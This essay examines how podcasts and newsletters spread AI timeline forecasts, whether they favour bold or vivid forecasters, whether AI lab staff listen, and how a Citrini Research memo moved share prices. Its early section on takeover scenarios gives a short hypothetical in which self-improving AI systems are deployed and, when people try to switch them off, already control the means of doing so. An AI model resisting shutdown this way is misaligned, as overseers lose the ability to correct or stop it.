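# How Interview Podcasts and Newsletters Spread AI Forecasts, and Which Forecasters They Favour

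## Podcasts, newsletters and the argument that they favour bold forecasters

Forecasts about advanced AI circulate in research papers, expert surveys, newspaper articles and books. Much of the discussion also takes place in long interview podcasts and email newsletters, where a host can talk for hours, or an author can write ten thousand words, about when powerful AI will arrive and what it might do. Company founders, investors and officials appear as guests and are probably in the audience too.

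This raises a worry about selection. If these media give most of their time to people who confidently name an early date or tell a gripping story of machines seizing control, the people who build, fund and regulate AI may be relying on an unrepresentative sample of expert opinion. The worry is plausible, but it combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

### The two media

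A long-form interview podcast is a series of recorded conversations, usually between a host and one guest, that each last about one to four hours. Episodes come as audio, usually with video and often with a transcript. A newsletter is writing that a named author or small team emails to subscribers and also posts online, often through the platform Substack. Some newsletters are free, some are paid, and many mix the two. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes the newsletter *Import AI*, whose paying subscribers can comment on posts and read special essays early.

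Podcasts and newsletters differ from older formats most obviously in length. A newspaper reporter may talk to a forecaster for an hour and print two sentences, and the reporter and an editor choose which two. A five-minute television interview has room for a date and perhaps one reason. A research paper has room for the full argument, but referees read it first, and few people outside the field read it afterwards.

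The other big difference is that the host and guest control the result. The staff of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs an interview podcast, described their methods about four years into the show. Interviews ran for three to five hours. Rob Wiblin, the host, called them collaborations: guests could see the questions beforehand and strike any they disliked, and could cut anything from the transcript afterwards. Few newspapers would offer a source those terms. Wiblin argues that guests will explain what they really think if they don't have to fear a careless phrase, whereas trained speakers simply evade a hostile interviewer. These shows do have editors, sometimes very active ones (the producer, Keiran Harris, mentioned cutting as much as 14 hours of tape down to two), but they lack an outside editor who answers to neither the host nor the guest.

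Newsletter subscribers sign up for a person. DiResta and Kleinfeld (2025), in *For Expertise to Matter, Nonpartisan Institutions Need New Communications Strategies*, describe a shift of influence from organisations to individuals, including "media-of-one" writers who earn their living from their readers. One of their examples is the journalist Matthew Yglesias, whose newsletter had about 18,000 paying readers in late 2024 and brought in more than $1 million a year after costs. His audience is tiny beside the *New York Times*'s 11.7 million subscribers, but audience size is a poor guide here. The worry about selection depends on elite reach, meaning how many of the people who make consequential decisions a work gets to. Clark puts the readership of *Import AI* at 70,000 a week, but that figure doesn't show how many of those readers make such decisions.

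### Timelines and takeover scenarios

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and the best ones give probabilities over a range of dates. In *Broad timelines*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives a median of 2038, meaning an even chance that the milestone comes by then, and an 80% chance that it comes between 3 and 100 years away. Ord's milestone is AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has given a median of 2045, but for the full automation of remote work, so the seven-year gap between the medians doesn't measure how much the two forecasters disagree.

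A takeover scenario is a step-by-step story of how AI systems could gain power that people cannot take back. In a short example, a company sets thousands of copies of its best model to work on designing the next one. Each generation speeds up work on the next, which forecasters call recursive self-improvement. The staff lose track of how the newest systems reason, but rivals are close behind, so the company deploys them anyway, first in its own security team and then in government. By the time anyone tries to switch the systems off, the systems control the means of doing so.

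### Four ways to stand out

People who complain about "overconfident" AI forecasters may have any of four different qualities in mind. Suppose the question is whether AI will be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs by the end of 2028, and suppose that most informed people put the chance at 10%. (The figure is invented.)

A forecast is confident if its probability is close to 0% or 100%, and bold if it is far from what most informed people expect, in either direction. Ruth says 1% when everybody else says 10%, so her forecast is confident but not bold. Omar's forecast of 50% is bold because it is forty points from the others, even though 50% is the least confident answer to a yes-or-no question.

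Petra agrees with the crowd on 10% but presents her forecast as a story, in which a particular San Francisco firm dismisses its accountants in March 2028 and the Senate holds hearings in June. Vividness here means named actors, dates and events that a listener can picture. Petra's full story must be less likely than 10%, because every added detail is one more thing that has to come true.

Lin says 12%, rather flatly, and has kept records. Lin gave about a 10% chance to 200 past events, and roughly 20 of them happened. This match between stated probabilities and how often events happen is called calibration. It is the only one of the four qualities that listeners can't detect from a single interview.

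Confidence can also mean how certain a person sounds, and Omar could sound certain while giving that 50%. Real forecasters mix these qualities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, both count as believers in short timelines. In February 2025 Amodei expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord reproduced it in March 2026, is for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but with only a 27% chance that the milestone comes by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. Amodei's forecast was confident, while Kokotajlo's is bold by most people's standards but not confident at all. Ord imagines a smart policymaker finally understanding the distribution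 and replying that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, which Ord thinks is a fair summary.

Whether a forecast counts as bold also depends on when it is made. Ord, drawing on the policy researcher Helen Toner, notes that "10 to 20 years" was a short timeline before ChatGPT, but by 2025 many believers in long timelines were giving that range. A forecaster who kept giving it throughout that period could have gone from bold to cautious.

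### How the channel grew

- 2016–2017: Clark started *Import AI* in 2016, according to *The Mind at the Frontier* (2026), a review of fifty of its issues. The 80,000 Hours Podcast released its first episode in June 2017, by the account on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.
- 2022–2023: OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and many more people wanted someone to explain AI to them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz began a weekly round-up of AI news the following February.
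- 2024: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta went on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel's interview show, in April. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, published the long essay "Situational Awareness" together with an interview of more than four hours on the same show.
- 2025: *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo and others, came out on 3 April with a three-hour Dwarkesh interview. Over the year podcasts overtook talk radio in the United States, with 40% of spoken-word listening time against 39%, in Edison Research figures that appear in Pew Research Center's *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio* (2026).
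- 2026: OpenAI (2026) announced on 2 April that it had bought TBPN, a daily talk show about technology. In August ChatGPT entered the ten biggest podcast advertisers at number seven, with an estimated $3.0 million for the month, according to Podscribe's *August 2026 Top Podcast Advertisers* (2026).

### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the case that these media mislead decision-makers looks like this:

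1. The people who build, fund and regulate AI use these media.
2. Hosts tend to pick forecasters who are bold or vivid.
3. The same guests appear on show after show, which multiplies the effect.
4. Conversation strips out doubt, so that a forecast sounds more certain on air than on paper.
5. Audiences take a speaker's certainty as a sign of knowledge, a habit that psychologists call the confidence heuristic.
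6. The forecasters whom decision-makers hear are therefore less reliable than those whom they do not hear.

Some published testimony suggests that influential people listen to these shows. TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024) described the podcast as "vital listening for those working on the technology" and noted praise from Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. But that is a magazine's judgement in a profile meant to explain why someone is influential, and a famous guest is not necessarily a regular listener. DiResta and Kleinfeld, who think the old system of gatekeepers has collapsed, still grant that reports and op-eds matter in elite technocratic circles. The premise that these shows influence decision-makers would be doubtful if memos, testimony and surveys showed that decision-makers took their forecasts mostly from in-house research or staff briefings. It would also be much weaker if the listeners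 already agreed with what they heard. Alex Kantrowitz, who hosts a technology podcast, made roughly that complaint about Silicon Valley's own shows in an Agence France-Presse report that the Malay Mail carried in April 2026, saying their audience is "already a converted one".

An older, more general version of the claim about hosts is that people who expect AI sooner have more reason to mention it, so their forecasts are heard more often whether or not hosts are involved. AI Impacts (2015), a project that studies AI forecasting, asked readers to imagine ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the 21st century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the others have no reason to, so their predictions go unrecorded. If each forecast is placed in the middle of its decade, all ten average 2050, but the five that the audience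 hears average 2025. This 25-year difference arises even though nobody has exaggerated or chosen forecasters badly.

It is unclear whether podcast guest lists favour bold forecasters. A forum user called bardoonii, who had collected risk estimates from AI safety podcasts, conceded that the guests skew towards people who already take the danger seriously, and that sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng rarely appear. This is one person's remark about one collection, and it describes a skew towards worry rather than boldness. Someone who flatly denies that there is any problem can be very bold. There are also clear exceptions. Wiblin (2026) gave Ord a long interview on the mistakes people make about timelines, and one of its main messages was "we don't know". Erdil and Barnett (2025), in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, spent an episode of Epoch AI's podcast scrutinising each other's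 long and short timelines. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for measuring how poorly pundits forecast, has been a guest of 80,000 Hours. A few exceptions cannot refute a claim about tendencies. Testing it would require comparing the guests with equally qualified people whom hosts could have invited.

Repeat bookings may mislead listeners by making one opinion look like several. Someone who hears the same forecaster on five shows may think that five experts agree. Harris's description of guests who go on "every single podcast" and deliver the same 60 minutes fits this account, but 80,000 Hours gave the habit as its reason for making long recordings, in which, it said, a guest has run out of prepared material by the third hour and has to say something new. If the new material includes caveats to the forecast, another booking could weaken the effect. The effect could also be weaker if cautious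 forecasters appear as often as bold ones.

A three-hour interview gives a forecaster a better chance than television does to explain a probability distribution, but editing can remove expressions of doubt. Harris's team removed filler words and false starts, and Harris would also cut questions that went nowhere, including ones where the guest said something like "I don't really have a good answer for that". That may be the most useful sentence in the recording for a listener trying to judge how much an expert knows. Wiblin acknowledged that the editing makes guests sound "incredibly fluent". DiResta and Kleinfeld point to a further pressure, which is that podcast guests are expected to chat about many subjects, including ones outside their deep knowledge. Comparing what forecasters say on air with the probabilities they have published would show whether their hedges survive. If they do,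 the premise that podcasts filter out doubt is wrong.

The common-sense assumption that audiences reward certainty may be wrong for this medium. According to DiResta and Kleinfeld, many people now distrust polished statements and judge credibility by how sincere a speaker seems, which speakers convey through a casual and even messy manner. Someone who says "honestly, I go back and forth on this" might therefore seem quite credible. Experiments in which listeners trust a hedged forecast as much as a firm one would count against that assumption, as would evidence that people stop rewarding certainty once they can see a speaker's record.

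The last step does not follow from the other five unless bold, vivid or certain-sounding forecasters are wrong more often. That assumption is hard to defend for AI, because informed opinion has moved a long way towards the people who used to look extreme. Ord cites the average forecast for artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across the board) on the prediction site Metaculus, which fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. Judged by the later average, the bold forecasters who gave short dates at the start of that period were more accurate than the average forecast at the time.

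The crowd's later forecasts can also be wrong, and they change quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video about why so many experts had lengthened their timelines, but opinion shifted back before the video was released. To refute the sixth premise, someone would have to compare guests and non-guests who answered the same question at about the same time, and show, once the answer was known, that the guests did no worse. Even that would not fully refute the argument, because a well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 30% chance can still mislead a minister who hears only the date.

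## Do the people who build AI listen?

The most direct evidence about staff at AI companies comes from a conversation among friends in Patel's *AMA* (2025), an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel answered listeners' questions with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers who had been on the show before. Douglas said that "we" have read "almost all the blogs that do in-depth treatises on AI", and that anything of high quality will almost invariably spread on Twitter (now X) and find readers. Patel said that "literally everybody who matters" will read a piece if it is good enough, insisted that he meant "literally", and gave Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" as an example.

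Douglas's remark is some evidence, because he builds AI systems and was describing his own habits. But it was about blogs, and the episode contains much less about listening to podcasts. Bricken called the podcast "awesome" and tried to remember when he first came across it, as might be expected of a friend and former guest. It is also unclear whether Douglas's "we" meant the three people in the room, his colleagues at Anthropic, or the many thousands of people in San Francisco who work on AI.

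Patel's claim has a different problem, which is that hardly anything could count against it. Anyone can dismiss an engineer who never opened the essay as someone who doesn't matter. Douglas recalled that at any event in the week after the essay came out, "every single person in the entire city" was talking about it. But his sample was people who go to events in San Francisco, which leaves out staff who work in London or don't go to events. People can also talk about a very long essay without having read it. The essay came out together with Aschenbrenner's interview on Patel's show, so even if everybody absorbed the argument, it would be hard to say how much the podcast contributed.

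Patel also offered a famous blogger's experience as evidence that readers find good writers quickly. The blogger had told him that he discovers a new blogger perhaps once a year, and that the rest of the world catches up about a week later. Patel took this to mean that the process is very efficient. But the blogger can only report on writers he discovered, not on good ones whom nobody noticed. If he links to the newcomers he finds, his links may also be why everyone else finds them within the week.

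Even if lab staff read all of this, it may not change what they believe. Douglas said in the same exchange that writing doesn't need a new insight if it gives people a clean way to express ideas they already have. If "Situational Awareness" spread for that reason, many staff could have read it and barely changed their forecasts. Some staff certainly take forecasts seriously. Bricken had stopped paying into his retirement account because he found it hard to imagine the money sitting there until he turned 60. But he works at a company that builds frontier models, and he didn't attribute his expectations to any blog or podcast.

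### Profiles and subscriber counts

Magazines have been generous in describing Patel's influence. In April 2025 *The Economist* released a podcast episode titled *Dwarkesh Patel: the man who has the ear of Silicon Valley*, with a blurb that called him the valley's "favourite podcaster". The blurb's evidence is his guest list, which includes Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. TIME had used much the same reasoning the year before.

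*Between Hype and History* (American Affairs, 2026), Sophia Brown-Heidenreich's review of Patel's book of interview excerpts, has somewhat better grounds because she writes as a member of the audience. She reports that "many, myself included" had come to look to the conversations for how to think about AI. But neither the review nor the magazine profiles give the share of any company's staff who listen.

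Kyle Paoletta, a less friendly observer, lends this a little support in Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* (2026), where he describes Patel's podcast, TBPN, *All-In* and *The a16z Show* as shows "produced by and for the AI insiders". But "insiders" covers people with very different jobs. Four venture capitalists host *All-In*, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz produces *The a16z Show*. Those two shows could reach every investor in AI and hardly any of the engineers.

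Paoletta puts Patel's YouTube subscribers at more than 1.4 million, but that total can't show whether the people who build AI listen. Suppose that 10,000 people in the world, an invented figure, do the technical work on the most advanced models. If all of them subscribed, they would make up only about 0.7% of the total, so it would look almost the same without them. Many of the other subscribers may not have come for AI. Patel has joked that, going by minutes watched, he hosts a Sarah Paine podcast on which he occasionally talks about AI. Paine, a historian, is by his account his most popular guest by far, followed by David Reich, who studies ancient DNA.

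A survey of company staff would be much better evidence than any of this. Devographics' *State of AI 2025* (2025), a survey of software developers that closed in March 2025, asked roughly the right questions: which newsletters people read for AI news, which podcasts they listen to, which video creators they follow and whom they follow on other social media. But it covered developers in general, not the staff of a frontier lab. It also asked about each medium separately, so its answers can rank podcasts against one another but can't show whether podcasts matter more than a group chat or a conversation at lunch. A more useful survey would take a random sample of research staff at a few named companies and ask each person which forecast last changed their mind and where they came across it.

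### X, group chats and the office

Brown-Heidenreich lists the ways information travels among AI researchers in San Francisco: conversations, chats on the encrypted messaging app Signal, Google Docs, informal blogs and, in the past few years, Patel's podcast. The podcast comes last, though the order may mean nothing. There is good reason to think that this group shares a lot of information in private conversation. Many of the researchers know each other from university, earlier jobs or house parties, and many live within a few miles of one another. All seven founders of Anthropic used to work at OpenAI.

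Forecasts probably reach people at AI companies faster through X than through any podcast. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the post went viral, and *All-In* released an episode about it three days later. In Douglas's account, "Situational Awareness" was also on Twitter first, the next day, and then in conversation for the rest of the week. X also sends people to the slower media. Bricken thought he might have found Patel through a blog post, which he believed Jeff Bezos had retweeted.

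Group chats raise a harder problem, because podcasts take ideas from them. Patel said he shares a group chat with Douglas, Bricken and others, that they often meet in person, and that "all the output from the podcast" comes from a few such people giving him ideas. He was surely exaggerating, since he also spends a week or two reading before each interview. But if he was half right, an idea could start with one Anthropic researcher, pass through the chat into an interview, and reach another Anthropic researcher who hears the podcast. In a survey, the second researcher would truthfully tick "podcasts", although the idea came from a colleague. Brown-Heidenreich described Patel's book as "a community talking to itself", which fits this rather well.

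Written work has clearly influenced at least one lab researcher. Bricken said that Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist with a personal website, had been a big influence on his thinking about how models learn and remember. Patel also interviewed Gwern in 2024, partly about AI scaling laws (the pattern by which models improve with more size, data and computing power), so a researcher could have heard some of the same ideas on the podcast.

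Forums are difficult to separate from newsletters because authors often post the same text in both. Papers have probably become a less important source for forecasts, since the major labs publish less than they did five years ago, according to Brown-Heidenreich. But staff don't need papers to learn about their own company's results. They can try unreleased models, look at training runs and argue about both in the company's Slack chat. For forecasting next year's models, that is better information than most podcast guests could give in public. It helps much less with what rival companies are doing, how governments will react or what the world will look like in 2040, so outside forecasters have more opportunity to influence engineers on those questions.

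The claim that either podcasts or newsletters are the main way AI company staff encounter forecasts is unsupported. The testimony suggests that staff first hear of forecasts on X and in private chats. They might still spend the most time on forecasts through podcasts, because an interview can last three hours and chat messages are short. Many researchers in San Francisco plausibly read long blogs and newsletters, as Douglas's remark directly supports, and many plausibly listen to podcasts, though the evidence for that is thinner. The argument about misled decision-makers could still hold, because a channel can mislead people without being the one they use most.

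### Putting a number on an important audience

People who fund videos and podcasts have a practical reason to measure elite reach. Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), tried to do it for Manifund, which funds AI safety projects, including videos. Their formula is:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

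They then divide the quality-adjusted minutes by what the videos cost to make. They estimate that a good AI safety channel produces 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar, compared with about 24 for a Super Bowl advertisement.

The first three factors together give the total time people spent watching. Abramovitch took view counts and video lengths from YouTube. For the share of each video watched, he used creators' own statistics when they sent them, and otherwise assumed 33%, after talking to several creators.

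Chen and Abramovitch account for elite reach with a factor for audience quality. A person picked at random from the world's population counts as 1, someone who will die immediately after watching counts as 0, and an audience of only the US president might count as a billion. They expect values to normally fall between 0.1 and 100, mostly around 1 to 10.

Fidelity covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it, relative to the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. If you would trade two minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores 0.5. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the rater wants to spread. That makes sense for a donor, but it doesn't measure reach. Two donors with opposite views on AI could give the same episode opposite signs, so anyone who wants to know who is listening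 should ignore this factor by setting it to 1.

A hypothetical 120-minute podcast episode with 100,000 views would get 3.96 million viewer-minutes, or about 40 minutes per view, if viewers watched 33% of it on average. But a video maker whose channels were in the ranking replied under the post that 33% was far too high for podcasts, and that the most-viewed podcasts on their own channel averaged 12%. At that rate, the episode would get 1.44 million viewer-minutes, or about 14 minutes per view. The two rates differ by a factor of 2.75, a large gap given that creators can look up the actual rate.

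The audience weight makes a much bigger difference. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a 12 and the audience of Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, a 4. Here is what the invented episode scores, in millions of quality-adjusted viewer-minutes, with fidelity and alignment both set to 1:

| Share watched | Audience weight 0.1 | Weight 4 | Weight 12 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
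| 33% | 0.396 | 15.84 | 47.52 | 396 |
| 12% | 0.144 | 5.76 | 17.28 | 144 |

An episode with the low watching rate and Miles's weight (17.28) scores higher than one with the high watching rate and the weight for Rational Animations (15.84). Across the whole normal range, the choice of weight can change the score a thousandfold.

The weights also rest on very little evidence. Abramovitch asked people whom they thought of as AI safety communicators. Almost everyone named Miles first, and a few said they owed their careers partly to his videos, so Abramovitch rated his audience much higher. The video maker raised what seems like a fair objection, that Miles comes to mind first because he started earliest and is one of the few who show their face on screen.

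Another objection in the same reply is weaker. The video maker, who had received quality weights of only 0.1 and 0.2, pointed out that one of the low-rated channel's most-watched videos is an interview with Miles, and argued that the channel's content could hardly be 60 times worse than Miles's. If the weights are for audience quality, this objection doesn't apply, because the same interview can reach engineers on one channel and teenagers on another.

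The audience weight is an average over viewers, so it depends on who they are. Suppose a frontier engineer counts for 1,000 and everybody else for 1. If 1% of viewers are engineers, the weight is about 11, and if 0.1% are, it is about 2. To choose between 11 and 2, you need to know what share of viewers are engineers, which is what you were trying to find out. A high score therefore can't be evidence that a show reaches important people, because it is calculated from an assumption about how many of them watch.

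Even the view counts were unreliable. According to the same reply, the ranking credited the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, with 17 million views, but that was the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel, and the podcast's episodes had about 1 million. The person who replied added that some podcasts buy views with advertising, and that getting only 50 likes on 20,000 views is a sign of this. View counts can also understate a podcast's audience. The host of *The Cognitive Revolution*, an AI interview podcast, told Abramovitch that he gets more engagement from audio-only listeners, whom YouTube doesn't count.

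Several critics thought that minutes were the wrong unit. One of them, Michael Dickens, suspected that the hundredth minute matters far less to a viewer than the first. Abramovitch answered that treating all minutes alike is close enough, and that longer works are more likely to make people act. He asked when anyone had ever done something because of a video of a minute or less.

The video maker took up that answer in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), arguing that if the goal is action, the formula should measure it. The best performer might then be Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel that Chen and Abramovitch had not listed. It made a video solely to get viewers to email their political representatives about AI. The video had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, at least one for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video with 1.4 million views,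 made with the same campaign group, apparently led to far fewer emails.

This is a better measure for campaigns aimed at the public, but it is hard to apply to AI companies. For an engineer, the equivalent might be moving to a safety team or urging a manager to delay a release, and neither is publicly counted. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* also concedes that a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. It describes technical podcasts such as Patel's as mainly informing people who already work in the field, but gives no audience figures to support this.

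Chen and Abramovitch never agreed on whether Patel belonged in the ranking. Chen wanted to include him because his channel reaches important people. Abramovitch thought very few of his videos counted as AI safety, and noted that when he had asked people to name AI safety YouTubers, nobody named Patel. They could both be right, since Chen was talking about the audience and Abramovitch about the subject matter. The informal poll doesn't resolve the disagreement, because an engineer could watch every episode Patel releases and still not think of him as an AI safety YouTuber.

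## What newsletters and podcasts have done to investors

The effect of newsletters and podcasts is easier to trace in investors than in engineers, because investors buy and sell at public prices. In February 2026 a newsletter published a story about AI wrecking the economy, and the next day the share prices of several companies in the story fell by between 6% and 9%. The newsletter probably caused part of those falls, but a lot of other news came out that day.

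### The Citrini memo

James van Geelen founded Citrini Research in 2023. It became the top finance newsletter on Substack after identifying early investments in AI and weight-loss drugs, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Citrini Research posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on Sunday 22 February 2026. Van Geelen wrote it with Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor who had been an analyst at Citadel, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*.

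The post is written as a memo to investors dated June 2028. In the memo's scenario, US unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

In the memo's story, the trouble starts in software, where AI coding tools have become good enough for a competent developer to copy the main functions of a business product in weeks. Customers threaten to build their own and demand discounts. ServiceNow, a real company that charges clients for each user, also loses revenue because clients that dismiss 15% of their staff cancel 15% of their licences. It cuts its own staff and spends the savings on AI, as do other threatened companies. In the memo's example, a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen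 by $15 million, which is why a weak economy doesn't slow AI purchases in the story.

Companies that profit from customers' habits suffer next. AI shopping agents check every price and don't default to one app, so DoorDash loses its dominance of food delivery. The agents also avoid card fees of 2–3% by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. This hurts Mastercard, and it hurts American Express more because its cardholders are also losing their jobs. One of them, a product manager who earned $180,000 at Salesforce, ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. White-collar workers account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending in the memo, so when they cut back, companies that sell to consumers weaken and buy more AI to protect their margins.

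The damage then spreads to lenders. Software companies default on loans from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, and some of the lost money belongs to life insurance customers. Markets crash in November 2027. By the following June, investors are asking whether even borrowers with excellent credit can keep paying their share of $13 trillion in mortgages.

The preface calls all this "a scenario, not a prediction". In a closing note set back in February 2026, the authors say they are "certain" that some of it won't happen, but equally certain that machine intelligence will keep accelerating. The memo itself uses real companies, exact percentages and invented headlines credited to Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*. The forecast is vivid and bold, but the memo gives no probability for the whole sequence of events. That probability could be quite low even if every step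 is plausible. If six steps each have a 70% chance, given the steps before them, the chance of all six happening is only about 12%.

### What else happened on 23 February

The S&P 500 fell 1.0% on the Monday, to 6,837.75, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 1.7% and the Nasdaq composite 1.1% (WTOP, *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026*, 2026). Individual companies fell much further. The table combines figures from the news site KQ2, the daily report *Stock Market Update* and Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* with market reporters' explanations.

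| Company | Change on the day | Reported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| KKR (private equity) | −8.9% | Named in the memo |
| Capital One (cards and banking) | −8.8% | Fear that AI will reduce spending by high earners |
| American Express | −7.2% | Named in the memo |
| DoorDash | −6.6% | Named in the memo |
| Mastercard | nearly −6% | The memo, which traders were citing |
| IBM | −13.2% | New programming features from Anthropic |
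| CrowdStrike (security software) | nearly −10% | An Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| C.H. Robinson (logistics) | −6.8% | Continuing fear of disruption by AI |

The largest fall in the table, IBM's, was unrelated to van Geelen and Shah's memo. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) likewise attributes IBM's fall to Anthropic's product and American Express's to the memo.

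Tariffs were also in the news. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs the week before. Trump responded with a 10% tariff under a different law and raised it to 15% the next day, over the weekend. The European Parliament paused its approval of a trade deal with the United States.

For weeks before the memo, investors had been selling shares in companies that AI might hurt. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 lost 1.6% on 12 February, more than on the day after the memo. By late February, investors had already wiped about $2 trillion off the value of software companies, according to *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong thought that an expensive market was "looking for an excuse to fall". If he was right, the memo may have determined which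 day investors sold and which companies they sold first, while their worry came from elsewhere.

The timing suggests that the memo alone may not explain the fall. It went online at 2:22 on Sunday afternoon in New York, about 19 hours before the stock market opened, so early readers could have sold at the opening bell. But Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, a commentary for the broker Interactive Brokers, noted that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and rose briefly before it fell. Perhaps most sellers learned of the memo from news stories during the morning. Sosnick, the firm's chief strategist, had never heard of Citrini before that day and was relying on press accounts of the post. If other professionals were in the same position, journalists did much to spread the newsletter's story.

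### How to test the claim

Reporters matched falls to causes by judgement. The standard statistical method is an event study, which estimates how a share would have moved without the news and subtracts that from what it did:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it tends to move with the market, both estimated from earlier months. Suppose American Express has an α of zero and a β of 1.2 (invented values). The market fell 1.0%, so the expected change was −1.2%. The actual change was −7.2%, which leaves an abnormal return of −6.0 percentage points. A researcher would then check whether a gap that large is rare for the company.

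Six points is a lot, but the calculation doesn't separate the memo's effect from that of any other news that hurt American Express that Monday. To separate them, a study needs a comparison group of similar companies that the memo didn't name. If other card lenders had abnormal returns of −4 points, only 2 of the 6 points could come from being named.

Even this comparison could mislead, because an investor who reads that American Express is in danger may sell every card lender, named or not. The comparison group would then include some of the effect it should exclude. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives an example from the same period, in which shares of Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after Anthropic announced a tool for legal work. Adjusting for the index has the same problem. If the memo pushed the whole market down, subtracting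 the market's fall removes part of the memo's effect.

A narrower time window usually helps. *It Is Imperative to Perform Event Studies Only with High-Frequency Intraday Data* (2024) argues for dividing each trading day into half-hours, plus one period before the opening and one after the close. A researcher could then see whether IBM fell when Anthropic's announcement appeared and whether DoorDash fell at some other time. But the memo came out on a Sunday, when the market was closed. The researcher would have to use the times of the first big news stories about it, and would then be measuring the effect of the coverage together with that of the memo.

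*Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that the usual event-study estimates are wrong when the model of normal returns is wrong, as it nearly always is. The error is worst in volatile periods, over long horizons and when the timing of the event depends on market conditions. February 2026 was volatile, and the timing of articles about AI destroying software companies, published while software shares were collapsing, was not random.

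Without a study of this kind, the best evidence is the pattern across companies. DoorDash is the strongest case. It delivers meals, so neither a tariff on imports nor a programming tool for IBM's customers gives investors an obvious reason to sell its shares, yet they fell 6.6% the day after a widely read memo told a story in which it was the leading victim of AI agents. The card companies provide similar evidence. Share price moves for every company in the memo would be more convincing, because reporters look for examples among the shares that fell. These should include the companies that do well in the story, such as Nvidia and other chip companies. Sosnick's midday note had semiconductor shares down as well, which looks more like general nervousness than investors acting on the story.

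The memo therefore probably caused much of the fall in the share prices of DoorDash and the card companies, and an unknown part of the 1% fall in the index. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called this perhaps the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

The S&P 500 gained 0.8% on the Tuesday, recovering nearly three-quarters of Monday's fall, and IBM won back some of its loss, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 2/24/2026* (2026). The chipmaker AMD had just announced a large deal with Meta, which may also have affected prices that day. By 2 March investors were watching oil prices and a war with Iran, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 3/2/2026* (2026), so later prices are very weak evidence of the memo's effect.

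On 6 July the S&P 500 stood at 7,537.43 (Associated Press, 2026), about 9% above its level on the Friday before the memo. This rise doesn't refute the memo, in which the index also climbs during 2026, to nearly 8,000 in October, and crashes a year after that. A reader who sold everything in February missed a gain that was part of the memo's scenario.

### Citadel Securities' reply

Citadel Securities, one of the biggest trading firms on Wall Street, published a rebuttal to the memo within two days, which is one sign of the memo's reach. In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), Frank Flight remarked that economists struggle to forecast job growth two months ahead, whereas a hypothetical post on Substack could apparently reveal the future of work with "significant certainty". His remark is a little unfair, because the memo was presented as a scenario, but it describes quite well how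 some readers treated it.

Flight cited current data showing that job advertisements for software engineers on Indeed were up 11% on a year earlier and that daily use of generative AI at work was "unexpectedly stable". These figures are evidence against the memo's opening, in which layoffs begin in early 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about 2027, when most of the fictional damage occurs.

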